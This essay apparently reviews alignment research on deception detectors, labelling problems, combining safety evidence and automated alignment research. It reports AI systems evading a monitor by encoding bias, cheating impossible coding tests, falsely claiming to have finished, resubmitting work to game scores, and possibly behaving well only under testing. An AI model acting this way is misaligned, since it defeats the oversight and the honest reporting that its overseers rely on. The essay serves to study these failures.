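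Even if the tools are meant only to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them, a correct suggestion needs comparing with what a good guesser would have said without them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each, they found that Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to show that the tools don't help to suggest hypotheses, but they do show why the comparison is needed.

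The same experiments can also test whether a model has special knowledge of its own workings. Models trained to predict how edits would change their behaviour improved a lot, roughly matching Opus on new cases. But when the experimenters trained two models on records of each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. The improvement seems to come from learning how a model tends to behave, which another model can learn too.

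Prompt experiments have an advantage over planted behaviours because their results are facts about a model that people use. Anyone with access to the model can rerun them. They also reveal causes that a reader might not suspect. In one case, a story turned from comedy to psychological decline because the prompt contained "hooked on" instead of "love".

But these experiments don't establish a mechanism. Renaming max and min shows that the names affect the mistake. It doesn't show whether the model never worked out the sum, or worked it out correctly before the names overrode the result. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because both predict the same change. An edit may also change several things at once. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used other language models to filter out such cases, and their main conclusions held with or without the filter.

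The method is also limited to behaviours that the investigating model noticed and that a clean edit could switch on or off. For those, running the edit is easier than using a tool to predict its result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues treat these cases as stand-ins for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. If the behaviour changes when an experimenter makes the prompt look less like a test, the model may have recognised the test, or it may have responded to something else in the new wording, and there is no record of which.

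## Alignment claims, where the cases themselves cannot be labelled

To tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, an experimenter has to find out what the model believed. The same question comes up in research on deception detectors, which are meant to flag when an AI system is trying to mislead people. To test a detector, researchers need transcripts they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the right examples yet, and they consider this the main obstacle to progress.

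Some alignment claims are about strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A system may also say something false by mistake, so to label a transcript, researchers have to know what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve, and the transcript often shows neither.

### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

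A dog that whines at the door, goes out and starts playing may have wanted its owner to think it needed the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting out of habit.

Language models raise the same doubt. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model made decisions from the summaries. On the artificial data they used, the model was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, so the bias got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the bias, or only picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.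 Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they think it would take a careful investigation to find out. For instance, if the model mentioned nationality openly after being told that nobody was monitoring the summaries, that would suggest it had planned to hide the bias.

Role-play causes a different problem. MASK, a public benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that they were, but it wrote the answer as a thriller scene, describing the agent's rigid posture and surging adrenaline. The answer is dishonest under MASK's rules. But a novelist whose character lies isn't deceiving the reader,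 and the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction.

Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All but one judged most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have made the model suspicious.

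Mislabelled role-play can make the wrong detector look better. Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts with the label "deceptive", of which 60 are really role-play and 40 are strategic deception. A detector that only recognises fiction catches 60 of them, while a detector that only recognises strategic deception catches 40. The useless detector gets the higher score. (The numbers are invented.)

A prompt can also change what a model believes. To get a model to lie about something simple, experimenters might tell Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and then ask what it is. Its answer, that it is Qwen, looks like a lie because it identifies itself as Gemini in other conversations. But when Smith and colleagues told it to stop role-playing, they found it very hard to get it to drop the claim, whereas the same request after a MASK prompt nearly always got it to identify itself as Gemini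 again. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect, so when it was told that it was Qwen, it probably wasn't just following instructions. If Gemini really believed that it was Qwen, its false answer was honest.

Smith and colleagues define a system as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. This works fairly well for animals because we know roughly what they want. A dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen presumably believes there is food there. A language model's aims are uncertain too, so several combinations of belief and aim can fit the same transcript. If Gemini says it is Qwen, it might believe that and be answering honestly, or it might believe it is Gemini and be doing what the prompt seems to ask.

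This is another case of non-identifiability, but here some labels may not exist. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, there may be no fact about which of several similar beliefs a model has.

### Attempts to get labels another way

One proposal is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and a strategic deceiver will usually have to make some. But researchers still need to know what the model believes. If they train a model to answer wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears, it may know the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a false line in a story should count as a statement the model knows to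 be false.

Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, hardly anyone would dispute labelling its answer deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, whose most sophisticated known deceptions depend on written reasoning. But if researchers rely on it alone, they will label a model honest whenever it deceives without revealing this in its reasoning. A detector that just searches the reasoning for talk of misleading people could then get a perfect score, while a better one that also caught the unwritten deception would appear to raise false alarms. Future models may plan more without writing anything down, or may write in a code that people can't read.

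Researchers can also try to plant a belief, usually by training a model on many invented documents that treat some claim as true. Slocum and colleagues found that this works only sometimes, and less often when the claim is implausible. Checking whether it worked takes the same methods as finding out what any other model believes. If the researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking. They could choose a belief that affects how the model writes even if the model never states it, such as one about the user's gender, but the model could still be acting as if it held the belief without holding it.

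Observing AI agents at work avoids some of the artificiality. If a coding agent claims to have run a test but its log shows that it didn't, its actions contradict its claim, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. But natural behaviour has many possible causes, and current models may never deceive strategically in such settings. Smith and colleagues still see value in building detectors for specific bad behaviours, since success would be much harder to fake. Those detectors would have a known target, but it would not be strategic deception.

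The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could tell whether it did, though they don't claim that it would fail. A company would want good evidence before it paused a deployment because of an alarm.

Correct labels might not be enough either. Most proposed detectors are probes, which look for a pattern in the activations that is common to all deceptive answers, but there may be no such pattern. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, where one piece moves away and opens a line for another, without any component that represents them, because it finds each one by searching for good moves. Deception in a language model could similarly come from many unrelated processes. Smith and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question, and researchers would need labelled examples to answer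 it.

These arguments seem strongest against claims that a detector works. Examples with doubtful labels can still help to rule out a detector. If a probe responds as strongly to an honest mistake as to a lie that the model planned in writing, there is little reason to trust it on harder cases.

### From single tests to an overall assessment

Before releasing a model, a developer has to weigh evidence from many such tests. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely it is that a system is safe. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or just one person's opinion. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research behind these assessments, with each generation helping to assess the next. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

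Bowkis and colleagues begin with the proxies that researchers use because they can't safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm. Someone has to judge how much an experiment on a proxy, such as a small model with a planted behaviour, reveals about a much more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues think that people are bad at these judgements and err in systematic ways. If so, a result can be correct in itself and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the more capable system.

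They next point out that the evidence has to be combined, and that its uncertainties are related. Two studies may use the same interpretability method, or the same AI agent may have written both. Reviewers also share biases. Suppose ten favourable results each double the odds that the next system is safe, and the assessor starts at even odds. If the results are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten depend on one flawed assumption, so that they would all have come out the same way, they count as a single result, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

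An assessor usually won't know whether the results share a flaw. Say that a safe system always produces a favourable result and an unsafe one does so half the time. Let s be the chance that the ten results share a flaw and so come out together. After ten favourable results,

odds of "safe" = 1 ÷ [ (1 − s) × (½)¹⁰ + s × ½ ].

| Chance of a shared flaw (s) | Odds of "safe" | Probability of "safe" |
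|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 168 to 1 | 99.4% |
| 10% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared flaw removes most of the apparent strength of the evidence. With s at 10%, a thousand more results of the same kind could not raise the odds above 20 to 1. The assessor would learn more by finding out what the results have in common and testing that. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI agents will produce much research based on the same few assumptions.

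Comparing test results two at a time may not reveal that the tests are related. Suppose an unsafe system passes test 1 half the time and test 2 half the time, independently, and passes test 3 exactly when its results on the first two are the same. Any two of the tests are then independent, but an unsafe system passes all three a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent. If a safe system always passes, three passes therefore multiply the odds that a system is safe by 4 instead of 8.

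An assessor could rely on a few key studies to keep the connections between pieces of evidence simple, but would then have to trust whoever chose the studies. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network of how their pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, though the network can only include the connections that somebody has noticed.

The remaining premise is that people can't safely wait for a deployed system to prove the assessment wrong. Physicists could recover from a mistaken theory by doing more experiments, but if developers wrongly clear a dangerous system, the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. A good outcome wouldn't show that the assessment was accurate either, because it would be almost as likely if the true chance of safety were 95% as if it were 99.9%.

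### Why automation could make errors harder to find

People already make all these mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI researchers might do worse, mainly because developers train them to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. To use invented numbers again, suppose 20 of 100 papers by people contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 16 of these. They accept the other 84 papers, of which 4, or about 5%, are wrong. Only 10 of an AI system's 100 papers contain a serious error, but training has left only the kind that reviewers miss. They accept all 100, so 10% of the accepted papers are wrong, about twice the share for people, even though the system made half as many errors.

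Carlsmith gives the example of a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail is good evidence only if Bob couldn't have made it up. Similarly, a convincing paper is weaker evidence when it comes from a system that can produce convincing papers whether or not they are right.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal to the tested model that it is being tested. They also cite company reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. Evaluators could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would have no such knowledge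 when an agent claims that the results of an experiment on one model carry over to another.

Developers could try to train agents for these judgements indirectly. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also get better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could get better at measuring something else. Another approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim or by splitting it into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

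All this supports the claim that such a research programme could fail without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show how likely that is. The likelihood depends on how often reviewers' mistakes are systematic, which nobody has measured for alignment research.

### Ten failures that can be scored

Some alignment problems are easier to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten of them, including flattery, jailbreaks, deception, social bias and invented claims. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods for a small language model and seeing one another's scores. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

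The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. A method's overall score is the geometric mean of the shares it closes on the n benchmarks, which is the nth root of their product. With two benchmarks, a method that closes half the gap on each scores 0.5, while one that closes the whole gap on one and none on the other scores 0. Methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were rejected.

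Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per problem from the agents to check that the agents hadn't just found tricks for particular benchmarks. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated multi-turn audit. The gains did not carry over when the agents could improve only one benchmark, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered.

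The methods reduced the problems but didn't necessarily come close to eliminating them. In two comparisons on flattery, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They note that the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so probably benefited from luck.

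In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, whereas in the main experiments Petri served as an independent check, so the 65% is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

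The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in most of these the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the count includes only cheating the monitor can detect. The same model, Opus 4.8, also ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so any blind spot it has could affect all three steps. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

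They present their results as evidence about problems that researchers can already measure, which leaves out new or rare problems because these have no benchmark to improve on. They cite Bowkis and colleagues and accept that the results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. Their benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they didn't test whether the gains survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

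The doubts about labels directly affect one of the ten problems, deception, which Chen and colleagues define as stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured". They name MASK as an example of a public benchmark for it. A better score on such a benchmark could mean the model lies less, or that it has become less willing to play characters who lie. The Petri audits make a general improvement more plausible, but a judge that reads transcripts also has to guess what the model believed.

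An assessor also shouldn't count the ten improvements as ten independent reasons to think a model is safe, because each is evidence of safety only if good behaviour on tests carries over to real use. If a model behaves better only when it recognises a test, all ten scores could improve without the model becoming any safer.

### Can measurement and experience answer the objection?

Jan Leike and Carlsmith, who both wrote before Bowkis and colleagues, give reasons to be more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists areas where researchers have a usable score. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers and 80% when trained on the supervisor's answers. The strong model has then recovered two-thirds of the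 gap between 60% and 90%. Researchers need the correct answers to compute this score, so it is available only for questions where somebody already has them.

Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he thinks they may not need to solve the whole problem, only to build an AI that does research about as well as they do, whose work they could understand because it is in their own field. He and Bowkis and colleagues probably disagree most about how well such review would work. If reviewers mainly miss errors at random, more review and repeated experiments will find them, but if training has selected for errors that reviewers can't see, more review by the same sort of people won't help much.

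A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* added that even the most routine research involves difficult judgements. An agent that writes code also decides what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can check those judgements separately from the routine work.

Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual work, because someone has to turn many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He proposes testing oversight methods on questions with known answers. Researchers could have one AI argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and see whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject reaches the right answer. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with its help. Or they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether an oversight method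 helps people find them.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, so the disagreement is smaller than it may seem. They suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects and checking whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They also propose asking agents to predict sets of related events. This would directly test whether agents can combine pieces of evidence that share errors, and agents that did badly at it shouldn't write safety assessments.

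Good results would be harder to interpret, because finished projects all reached an answer, and researchers may not be able to reach one about whether an advanced system is scheming. Carlsmith acknowledges that the tests are hardest to run in fields such as philosophy and futurism, which most resemble conceptual alignment research. Still, the tests would give researchers real error rates on difficult questions, where they now have very few.

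Experience with released models has also changed people's minds. Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot" and Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler. During 2025 he became worried enough to write an internal memo. Later models did much better in audits, and he now says the memo has not held up. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) likewise reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

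Alignment research does get some correction from experience. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. They worry about more capable systems that do neither, and about mistakes too harmful to learn from.

Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test whether a very powerful system would take over if it had the chance, but argues that evidence often lets us predict things we haven't seen. For example, he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob won't stab him, even if he has never handed Bob a knife. That seems right, but partly because many people like Bob have held knives. Nobody has comparable experience with systems that could take over. Carlsmith also considers it a crucial problem that such a system might behave well to pass the tests, and Bob's good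 behaviour would be much less reassuring if he were trying to get hold of the knife.
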